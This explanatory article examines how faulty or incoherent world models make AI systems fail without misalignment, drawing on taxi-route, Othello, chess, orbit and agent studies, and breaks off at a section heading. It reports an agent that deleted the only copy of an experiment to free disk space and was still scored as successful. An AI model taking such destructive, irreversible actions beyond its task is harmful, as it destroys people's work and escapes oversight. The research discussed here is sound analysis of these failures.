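# Brittle and incoherent world models as a cause of AI accidents without misalignment

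## What is a world model, and how can a faulty one cause an accident?

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of the states of its environment and how they change, which it uses to predict or act. In a chess program, it may be an exact record of where the pieces stand. In a chatbot, it is much less exact information about streets, files, medicines and people, spread across billions of numbers. A system with a faulty world model can cause harm while pursuing exactly the goal its operators gave it. Such harm is an accident because neither the operators nor the system's goal called for it. This differs from misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal other than the one its developers or users intended.

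Suppose a city with two bridges has a route planner that learned from millions of past journeys, most of them over the old bridge. Its routes are right on every normal day, but its training data included no bridge closures. When engineers close the old bridge for repairs, the planner keeps sending cars to the barrier. It has the right goal, which is to get people to their destinations quickly, but its model of the city is wrong because it treats bridges as always open.

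### Learning from prediction

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. During training, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Most LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network in which information passes through many layers of simple connected units. A mechanism called attention lets the network draw more on the parts of the input most relevant to the token it is processing.

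This procedure does not require a correct picture of the world. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that next-token prediction was not designed for learning how an environment behaves, but that the training text is full of events, actions and consequences, so a model can learn a good deal about them. In an example from the forum post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, GPT-2, an early language model, names Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with a probability of 83.4%. The weights must therefore contain that fact in some form, but this does not show that GPT-2 understands who Darwin was.

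Training reduces a model's average error, so it can leave large errors in rare situations. Write d(s) for the share of the training data that comes from situation s, and e(s) for the model's typical error in that situation. Training reduces the sum of d(s) × e(s) over all situations. A situation that makes up one part in 100,000 of the data adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the model is badly wrong about it. Test scores have the same weakness when the test comes from the same source as the training data. If the old bridge closes one day in a thousand and the planner fails only on those days, it still scores 99.9%.

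A model can still be right about rare states, the situations that its training data hardly ever contained. A planner that had learned the general rule that roads sometimes close and that it must then find another route would handle its first closed bridge well. But on normal days the two planners give the same routes and earn the same score. Their routes and scores differ only under distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use.

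### What counts as having a world model

People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu's list of things called world models includes video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict their own next action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose an experimentally testable definition and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner.

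A robot moves around a real living room, which is the world, W. Its neural network turns the camera image into a pattern of internal activity, Z, and then turns Z into motor commands. The robot's position on a floor plan, M, is a much simpler description of the world. A person can find M by looking at the room and marking the position on the plan. The network contains the world model M if a *simple* function of Z gives the same position. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could work out the position from almost any input, so its success would reveal little about the network. For the same reason, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the camera image.

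In practice, the simple function is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know a certain fact, record the activity, and train the probe to predict the fact from the recordings. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the information is present in the network.

This definition lets us distinguish between predicting well, representing the world correctly, and using that representation when acting. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and representation with a tic-tac-toe program that could predict every next board position correctly from a lookup table of move sequences. Few people would say that such a program had a model of the game. A system can also represent the world correctly without using the representation. For example, a robot's network might contain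 a perfect floor plan in one part of Z while the motor commands depend only on another part. The robot would still hit the sofa, even though a probe would find the floor plan in its network.

Researchers have to intervene on a representation to show that a network uses it. The standard example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one, so it used the representation at least to some extent.

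Most large systems will fall between having a full world model and having none. Li and colleagues speculate that a general-purpose system can at best have a "local" world model, which holds for some states of the world and not for others. They note that a well-known network trained on the board game Othello has an internal representation of the board but also relies on various brittle heuristics. A brittle heuristic is reliable in common situations but fails sharply under small or rare changes.

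A world model can also be incoherent, meaning that its parts cannot all be true of the same world. For example, a model of a city might imply different streets leading away from a corner depending on the route taken to reach it. Researchers found roughly this in a network trained on New York taxi rides. According to the forum post, LLMs in general are incoherent in this way, containing many implicit models ("a bunch of fragments") and switching between them without any clear rule for which one applies. One reader replied that false answers come less from incoherence than from the later training stage, where human raters reward a confident attempt over "I don't know". The post gives illustrations but no measurements, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

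### The agent loop

A system that only answers questions does not need to do more than predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as a model that software connects to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with much less human oversight. The agent repeatedly observes something, forms or revises a belief about the state of the world, and chooses an action, which changes the world it will observe next. "Belief" here means the representation of the situation on which the system acts, and does not imply consciousness.

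Control theory has an exact account of how an ideal agent would revise its belief, which Zhu sets out. The agent first predicts, from its previous belief and its last action, how probable each state now is. Then it multiplies the probability of each state s by the probability of seeing the new observation o if s were true:

new belief in s ∝ p(o | s) × predicted probability of s

This calculation shows why it can be so hard for a system to correct its own faulty world model, although language models do not literally carry it out. If the planner's world model gives "the bridge is closed" a probability of zero, multiplication leaves it at zero whatever the evidence. When the planner sees a line of stationary cars at the riverbank, it will become more confident in the best explanation it does have, perhaps a traffic jam, and wait for the jam to clear.

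Zhu also describes a shortcut called certainty equivalence, in which a controller acts as if its best estimate of the state were true. This is provably optimal for problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but it can be reckless elsewhere. For example, a planner that is 95% sure a bridge is standing may reasonably drive on if being wrong means taking a detour, but not if it means driving into the river.

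An agent's goal is separate from its world model. In Zhu's formulation, the task affects which action the agent chooses and how well it scores, but not the rules by which the world changes, just as choosing a new destination doesn't change the layout of the streets. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats the goal, the world model and the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) as three quantities, any two of which constrain the third. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. The paper recovers a world model from a policy and a goal, and proves that any agent that performs close to optimally across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

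That theorem doesn't rule out capable agents with faulty world models, because it applies only where its premise holds. A planner that gets everyone home on normal days meets the premise for those days, but the theorem doesn't show that its world model is accurate for a morning when the bridge is shut.

An agent can also fail when it turns its beliefs and goals into action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into its belief about the current state, its preferences over outcomes, and a decision mechanism that uses both to choose an action. They stress that faults in any of these can produce similar behaviour but need different repairs. They tested a model in a small grid world, drawn in text, where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three of the failures they examined, the model walked into a wall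 even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same position. These three cases are only illustrations, and the report and the move came from separate runs of the model, but the failures are hard to explain as ignorance of the wall.

### Why a wrong belief costs more in an agent

If a route planner's map wrongly shows a closed road as open, a driver following the displayed route sees the barrier and turns round, losing ten minutes. But when the planner steers the vehicle itself, no one checks for the error before the planner acts on it, and some actions can't be undone.

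Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. The agent's goal was legitimate and each step looked reasonable, but it wrongly treated the directory as expendable. Across all runs, an audit flagged only 65 unsafe actions, but 75% of them were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk.

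Later steps also build on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent's options for recovery shrink as a task goes on, for example when it drops backups too early. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, a software-engineering agent erred on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and on 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this increase is probably due to hard tasks, which produce clusters of mistakes whether or not one causes the next. But an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) suggests that earlier errors do cause later ones. When a model could see only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its own past errors, it worked correctly for longer. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem.

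An agent's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Zhu notes that an agent trained on human demonstrations learns from the situations that humans got into, but then has to act in the situations that its own actions create. A small error puts it in a situation slightly different from those it learned from, where it is more likely to make another error. A longer run also gives the agent more chances to reach a state that its world model gets wrong. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching such a state, a run of 200 steps would reach at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

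How much lasting damage this causes depends heavily on the feedback the environment gives. The software agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues overlooked their own first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages revealed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they got less usable feedback and solved only 19%. A directory with the only copy of an experiment usually has no safeguard like the barrier in front of a closed bridge.

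### The chain behind the worry

A faulty world model can cause an accident without misalignment only if four conditions all hold, so preventing any one of them prevents the accident.

1. Good prediction can hide a faulty model. The averaging argument and the lookup table show that this is possible in principle; how often it happens in trained networks is a matter for experiment.

2. The fault appears in rare states. A planner that was wrong about ordinary streets would fail its tests, and its developers would repair it or drop it. The faults that survive until release will tend to sit where the tests seldom looked.

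3. The agent acts without noticing. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, had agents keep a written record of the state of a simulated world and compared it with the true state at every step. Among failed runs near the point where the tasks became too hard, the record had gone badly wrong before the agent's first invalid action in 71–78% of cases, typically two steps before. The models were small and the worlds artificial. In the more realistic runs of Rahman and colleagues, the agent never noticed its first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one, which also means that in a majority it did notice, at least eventually.

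4. Harm follows although the goal was right. The action has to matter, and nothing may stop or reverse it in time. And the explanation has to lie in what the system took to be true. An agent that deletes the experiment because it has come to value free disk space for its own sake does the same damage, but it is misaligned, and a better map of the disk would not have helped.

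## How can a model predict almost perfectly and still fail tests of its map?

Much of the worry about incoherent world models comes from an experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions. Nearly every turn was legal, but the street map implied by the turns could not exist. Earlier researchers had judged networks trained on chess or Othello by how often the network's top prediction was a legal move. Vafa and colleagues argued that a network with no information about the world it predicts can score almost perfectly on this test. They built two measures that test predictions more than one move ahead.

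### Why one legal move proves so little

Testing a network's map requires a true map to compare it with, so Vafa and colleagues used only worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the single next state for each state and move. Illegal moves lead to a dead-end state. In Manhattan, a state is the taxi's current corner plus its destination, and a move is a compass direction such as north.

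In such a world, perfect prediction would be enough. The paper proves that if a network gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one, after every valid history, then it can generate all the valid sequences and no others. But a network that does this almost perfectly can still have a map that is very far from the right one, as a variant of Connect-4 shows.

In this variant of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. But if the board is 1,000 rows high, each column can hold 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states, and every guess in those states is legal.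 Counting legal moves would therefore give this model a score of over 99%.

A better test follows from a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s. In the smallest automaton for a given set of valid sequences, any two distinct states have at least one continuation that is valid from one and invalid from the other, though it may be long. Suppose column 1 has room for three more discs on one board and five on another, with plenty of room elsewhere. Every continuation of up to three moves is legal on both boards, and the difference appears only when a player drops a fourth disc into column 1. For one pair of boards in the paper, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves reveal no difference.

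### Compression and distinction

Both measures start from two histories, s₁ and s₂, which lead to the states q₁ and q₂. L(q) is the set of continuations valid from state q, and Lₘ(s) is the set the network accepts after history s. Trained networks give every move at least a tiny probability, so the definition of "accepts" needs a threshold, ε. Vafa and colleagues set ε at 1% and count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its moves a probability above that.

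The true boundary B(q₁, q₂) contains the continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, each cut off at the first move that makes the difference. The network's boundary Bₘ(s₁, s₂) contains the continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, cut off in the same way. Then:

boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lₘ(s₁) ∖ Lₘ(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) ∖ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

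The vertical bars mean the number of members in a set, and "∖" means "in the first set but not the second". Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

The distinction measure compares histories that lead to different states and reports both numbers. The compression measure compares two histories that lead to the same state, so a pair passes only if the network accepts the same continuations after both. For the taxi networks, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history and failed the pair if the network rejected any of them after the other.

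A network with the right map must do well on both measures. The Connect-4 guesser behaves the same way after every history, so it would pass every compression test but score zero on distinction recall. A compression failure is an example of the incoherence described earlier.

### The taxi networks

The researchers took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi rides in early 2014 and matched them to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. The network never receives this map, only training examples that each consist of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker.

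The taxi data didn't include the routes that drivers took, so the researchers generated three training sets of routes. The first contained the shortest path for each ride. The second contained "noisy" shortest paths, the quickest routes under 50 different patterns of invented traffic. For the third, they ignored the rides and generated random walks of up to 100 steps. They trained transformers with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and for each training set analysed the one that predicted unseen routes better. This was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

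The networks were very good at planning routes. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96–99% of their routes followed real streets, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the true shortest path. They also did well on the older tests, but not on the new ones:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current corner | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
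|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. A compression precision of 0.10 means that when two routes led to the same corner, with the same destination ahead, the shortest-path network accepted different onward turns about nine times out of ten.

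This network's training data contained only efficient turns, which gave it little basis for assigning any probability to legal but pointless ones. This could explain much of its low distinction recall. It doesn't explain the compression failures, because the best way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. However, the histories in this test came from random walks, which look very different from shortest paths. The score is therefore better evidence about the network's map in unfamiliar situations than on ordinary journeys.

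The threshold is a bigger problem. If a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, the test counts this as a contradiction. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc, and the random-walk network's score depends heavily on it. The network's compression precision is 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and rises to 0.79 with a threshold of 0.01%, while both distinction scores are still at least 0.97. Vafa and colleagues, who report these results, point out that no threshold gives any network good scores on every measure. The networks trained on efficient routes had distinction precision below 0.5 at every threshold, so the evidence against their maps is strong, and stronger than the evidence against the random-walk network's map.

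### What happens after a forced turn

Incoherence would matter little if the directions were always good, so Vafa and colleagues tested the networks with detours. At each move there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace the network's turn with a random legal one, after which the network had to carry on from the new position. They made sure that a valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

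| Chance of a forced turn at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The 1% is the chance of a forced turn at each move, not the share of streets that are closed. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of such routes would include at least one forced turn. The network's share of valid routes fell by a similar amount, 30 percentage points. This rough arithmetic suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

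A forced turn puts the taxi in one of the rare states described in the previous section, somewhere an efficient route to its destination would seldom go. From there, the network starts to give directions along streets that don't exist. With no forced turns (0%), the shortest-path and random-walk networks have the same score, so the problem isn't visible.

The researchers reconstructed a street map for each network from 6,400 routes it generated. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could. When a network made an impossible turn, their algorithm added whichever false street allowed the greatest number of the turns that followed. In the main version, false streets could be at most half a mile long, and at most four streets could lead out of any intersection. Even so, the map from the random-walk network has streets labelled north-west that head east, and others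 that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

A reconstructed map might look absurd just because random errors were drawn as new streets. As a control, the researchers took valid routes from the true map, corrupted the same proportion of them at random, and ran the same algorithm. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random. But the algorithm assumes that each turn describes the corner where the taxi really is. A network that had lost track of its position would also produce false streets, so we can't tell from the reconstruction alone whether the network had a wrong map or had misjudged its position on a correct one.

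### Does varied training fix the problem?

The random-walk network handled detours far better than the others. Comparing it with the shortest-path network doesn't isolate the effect of varied routes, because it was also larger and learned from about 40 times as much data. The noisy-shortest-path network is a better comparison because it had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk network. It also processed more text in total, going through its 1.7 billion tokens five times while the random-walk network went through 4.7 billion once, yet it did worst on detours. The variety of the routes is therefore the more likely explanation. Efficient routes don't double back or go round the block, so a network can predict them well without learning where such moves lead.

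Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two existing Othello networks. The one trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00, and the one trained on synthetic games had 0.98. The championship network completed 100% of games legally without forced moves, 66% with a 1% chance of a forced move, and 5% with a 10% chance. The synthetic-game network completed at least 96% legally at every rate.

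Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks on either random games or human and engine games, and those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The researchers then tested each network against an opponent that played White and always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. This method needs no threshold, because a single illegal move shows that the network doesn't follow the rules.

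A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of these games. One trained on 16 million human games did so in a little under 40%, but each test game had begun with ten moves from the network's own training data. When the games began with 60 random legal moves instead, the human-game network's failure rate rose to 86%. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the rate rose from 11% to about 50%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on sensible play strongly favours a few good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. It therefore looks reliable until it faces unfamiliar ones.

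Many of the chess networks also became unreliable quite suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest games in training. The way a bishop moves doesn't depend on the move number, so these networks must have learned something other than the rules.

Random training games didn't solve the problem in chess. The network trained on them failed in 67% of games even against the random opponent, more often than the human-game network did after its unfamiliar openings. Random data probably worked better in Manhattan because it covered the map thoroughly. The taxi network trained on 4.7 billion tokens of random walks over 4,580 corners, so its training data included each corner about a million times on average. No training set could cover chess positions this thoroughly, let alone the situations that an agent with a computer can get into. More data made the chess networks more reliable, but all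 24 still made some illegal moves.

### From predicting orbits to predicting forces

A good world model should also help with new questions about the same world. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's laws also give the force on it and apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks get from predictions like Kepler's to a model like Newton's. They used an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern that a learner falls back on when its data leave a question open. The researchers train an already trained network further on a small new dataset in which the answers depend only on the true state of the world. They then look at how it answers for inputs that the dataset didn't cover, and repeat this with many datasets.

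When the answers are yes or no, two numbers summarise the result:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

They play the same roles as compression and distinction but concern what the network learns next rather than the moves it already predicts. A reported score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

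For the main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then gave it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, but it predicted the force at the remaining points badly.

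They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to find a law that matched its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

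Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. It may not follow any law, since symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow none. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so a network given only positions can't infer the mass. But mass can't explain the failure in our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled the forces so that mass didn't matter.

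Some knowledge did transfer in Othello. When the researchers trained networks on a new task, judging whether black or white had more pieces on the board, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. But when they trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often produced a board that had errors but allowed exactly the right next moves. On the probe, too, networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, because they had learned only as much of the board as their training task required.

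Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result partly to the experiment's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from data that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to predict the next one in Newtonian mechanics but too few to fit an ellipse, and when the network was given only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

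Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's force, at least in this simplified setting with a single time step. But they did so only after researchers who already knew the answer removed an easier way to predict. The ellipse also describes these orbits correctly, so a network that relies on it has a narrow world model, not an incoherent one. The ellipse-based network predicted more accurately than the force-based one, so training for prediction alone would have favoured it.

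### Tests of language models

Nearly all of these results come from fairly small networks trained from scratch on a single world with exact rules. A taxi network has only a list of turns to work from, while a large language model has been trained on text about maps and road closures, and an agent can often check where it is. It's therefore unclear how far these results apply to the systems people now use, and the tests of language models are less thorough.

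Vafa and colleagues included one such test in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression precision was only 0.21, which means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually judged some further clue possible after one set but not after the other. The highest score in the paper's table is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

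Unlike the map reconstruction, the puzzle test did not control for ordinary mistakes. The researchers tried five further clues on each pair, and the pair failed if the model's answers disagreed on any of them. If a model judged 90% of clues correctly and made its mistakes at random, its two answers would match on 82% of clues, and it would pass only 0.82⁵, or about 37%, of the pairs. The low scores might come from a moderate rate of reasoning errors rather than an incoherent picture of the seats. The models are also several generations old.

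Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the orbit test on three stronger models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models' training data include plenty of text about gravity, so they probably failed to recognise that Newton's law applied. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence.

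An experiment by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, comes closer to the taxi design. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, 4 by 4 or 5 by 5, and gave the model the words along a random walk through the grid. The model also saw examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", written only as pairs of words, and had to apply the rule to a new word. To do this, it had to work out the grid from the walk and then use it. In other versions, the hidden layout was a line, and the model saw pairs of neighbouring words.

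The smaller open models' internal activity came to mirror the hidden grid, but they still did badly on the task. A stronger group of models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had some success on lines, but the whole group's accuracy collapsed on grids. When the researchers described the grid explicitly, the two Gemini models they checked scored almost perfectly, so the rule itself was not the problem. These models could use a map they were given much better than one they had to work out from a walk, even when it had only 16 or 25 places.

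Newer models have done better on a different kind of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability estimates fit together. If a flight has a 0.8 chance of being late in a storm and a 0.1 chance otherwise, and the chance of a storm is 0.2, its overall chance of being late must be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. A model that gives these estimates separately may contradict itself. Unlike the seating puzzles, the test can distinguish lasting contradictions from differences caused by rewording a question. Two of the seven frontier models tested were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Within every model, large inconsistencies tended to go with inaccurate answers, but longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

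Researchers can also inspect a language model's world model directly by having the language model write it as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 134 game programs that ran correctly, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version, mostly because the models had added structure that the reference lacked. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since there are often several reasonable ways to turn a game description into a program. But two working programs could describe quite different worlds. For open-ended situations, 10 of 11 programs by Claude involved chance, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

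## Do these failures come from a wrong map or from misuse of a correct one?

The impossible turns that Vafa and colleagues recorded in 2024 could come from a wrong map or from a mistake about the taxi's position on it. In a September 2026 preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the taxi network trained on random walks. They conclude that its map of Manhattan is accurate, and that it makes illegal turns when it loses track of the taxi's position. If they are right, the fault lies in localization, which means working out which state of the world one is in, rather than in knowing how the states are connected.

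### Thousands of corners in a small space

After each move, the network's activity at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a 1,600-dimensional space. To find how the network represents a particular corner, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activity over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all corners. This gives a direction in the space, called a feature. To read the taxi's position at any moment, they looked for the corner whose direction best matched the current activity.

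At most 1,600 directions in a 1,600-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, and Manhattan has more than 4,500 corners. The network also fits 90% of the variation between corners into just 244 dimensions. The corners' directions therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition. The average angle between a corner's direction and the closest other one is 48°, which has a cosine of about 0.67. So when the activity points to one corner with a strength of 100, it also points to another with a strength of about 67. This does no harm as long as the right corner is clearly the strongest.

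### The evidence for an accurate map

The researchers could read the taxi's position from the features with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners, on rides they had not used to find the features. That adds little to the 2024 results, in which a probe identified the current corner 99% of the time. It matters more whether the network uses these features when it chooses a move.

To test this, Beckmann and colleagues used an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. The researchers subtract that corner's feature from the network's activity and add the feature of a corner one block west of the destination. If the network uses these features to choose its moves, it should now go east. In 200 such tests, the network made the move that suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with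 the features of random corners. In a larger set of tests, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of 4,202 corners.

A map must also represent the streets between corners. The researchers could recover the exact set of legal moves from a corner's feature alone for 99.4% of corners. To test whether the network also represents where each street leads, they inserted a corner's feature, gave the network a move such as "east", and measured which of 4,516 corner features grew the most. The feature for the correct next corner grew the most for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%.

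A map that was wrong about a quarter of its streets would not be very good, but some of the errors may come from the test, which replaces much of the network's normal activity with averages and supplies only one past position, while the network normally draws on several. In a second test, the researchers trained probes to read the next corner from the network's activity during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for corners they had not trained on. This shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Scores on the two tests can also move in opposite directions. Over most of a smaller network's training, the score on the second test rose from 72% to 83%, while the top-five score on the first fell from 59% to 32%. The evidence that the network has the right streets is therefore good, but weaker than the evidence that it has the right corners.

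Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", a circular pattern in the network's activity that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%. The network can therefore follow the streets correctly and still fail to reach its destination.

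### How a correct map leads to an illegal turn

The taxi network never receives observations of its location. It works out each new position mainly from its own representations of the last few. On rides of about 30 moves, Beckmann and colleagues could read the current corner 99.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 14.8% when they erased the position information from all earlier moves, but was 91.7% when they kept only the last six positions.

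They then looked at the network's failures under what they call the stress test, the conditions in which the 2024 researchers had collected routes for their reconstructed map. The destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training, and the network wanders because it learned from random walks. It therefore often ended up "deep and far", at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of situations on rides like those in training are deep and far, compared with 5.4% in the stress test, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. An illegal move was therefore more than 20 times as likely in these situations as in the rest of the stress test.

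The failure begins when the signal for the current corner weakens, meaning that the network's activity points less strongly in the true corner's direction. The signal is weaker on unlikely routes and when the destination is far away, and it drops sharply when the taxi is deep and far. With the same moves, changing only the destination from near to distant weakened the signal in 87% of cases. The researchers don't know what purpose this weakening serves.

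A weak signal is vulnerable to interference, meaning other activity in the same few dimensions that happens to point towards wrong corners. Suppose the true corner's signal has strength s. A wrong corner whose direction is at an angle θ to it then gets s × cos θ without any interference. In simplified form, the wrong corner becomes the strongest when the interference in its favour, n, makes up the difference:

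n > s × (1 − cos θ)

With cos θ at 0.38, the wrong corner needs interference of 279 when s is 450, but only 151 if s falls to 244. When interference reaches that level, the network chooses a move that suits the wrong corner, and that move may follow a street that doesn't exist where the taxi is.

The researchers could also produce this failure on purpose. They took situations late in a ride where the failure had not occurred and pushed the network's activity towards a wrong corner. The network then chose an illegal move in up to 48% of cases, and every one of these moves was legal at the wrong corner. A push of the same strength in a random direction produced illegal moves in 12% of cases.

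Only about a quarter of the illegal moves in the stress test fit this pattern exactly. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 of them into types and tested what happened when they removed the interference:

| What happens before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed by clearing interference |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong corner with an overlapping direction becomes strongest | 25% | 80% |
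| The right corner is strongest, but wrong ones still contribute illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| The position signal is so weak that an unrelated corner becomes strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A feature that promotes giving up is active, along with strong interference | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one anyway.

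The last column is the best evidence against a wrong map. Clearing the interference, which leaves only the true corner's signal, removed most of the probability on illegal moves in every type of failure. If the network's map had a false street leading north from some corner, a clearer signal that the taxi was at that corner would not remove the street.

This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' 2024 control, in which random errors did much less damage to the reconstructed map. A network that is wrong about its position tends to make moves that follow the streets of some other intersection, so its errors aren't random.

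### Why most slips do no harm

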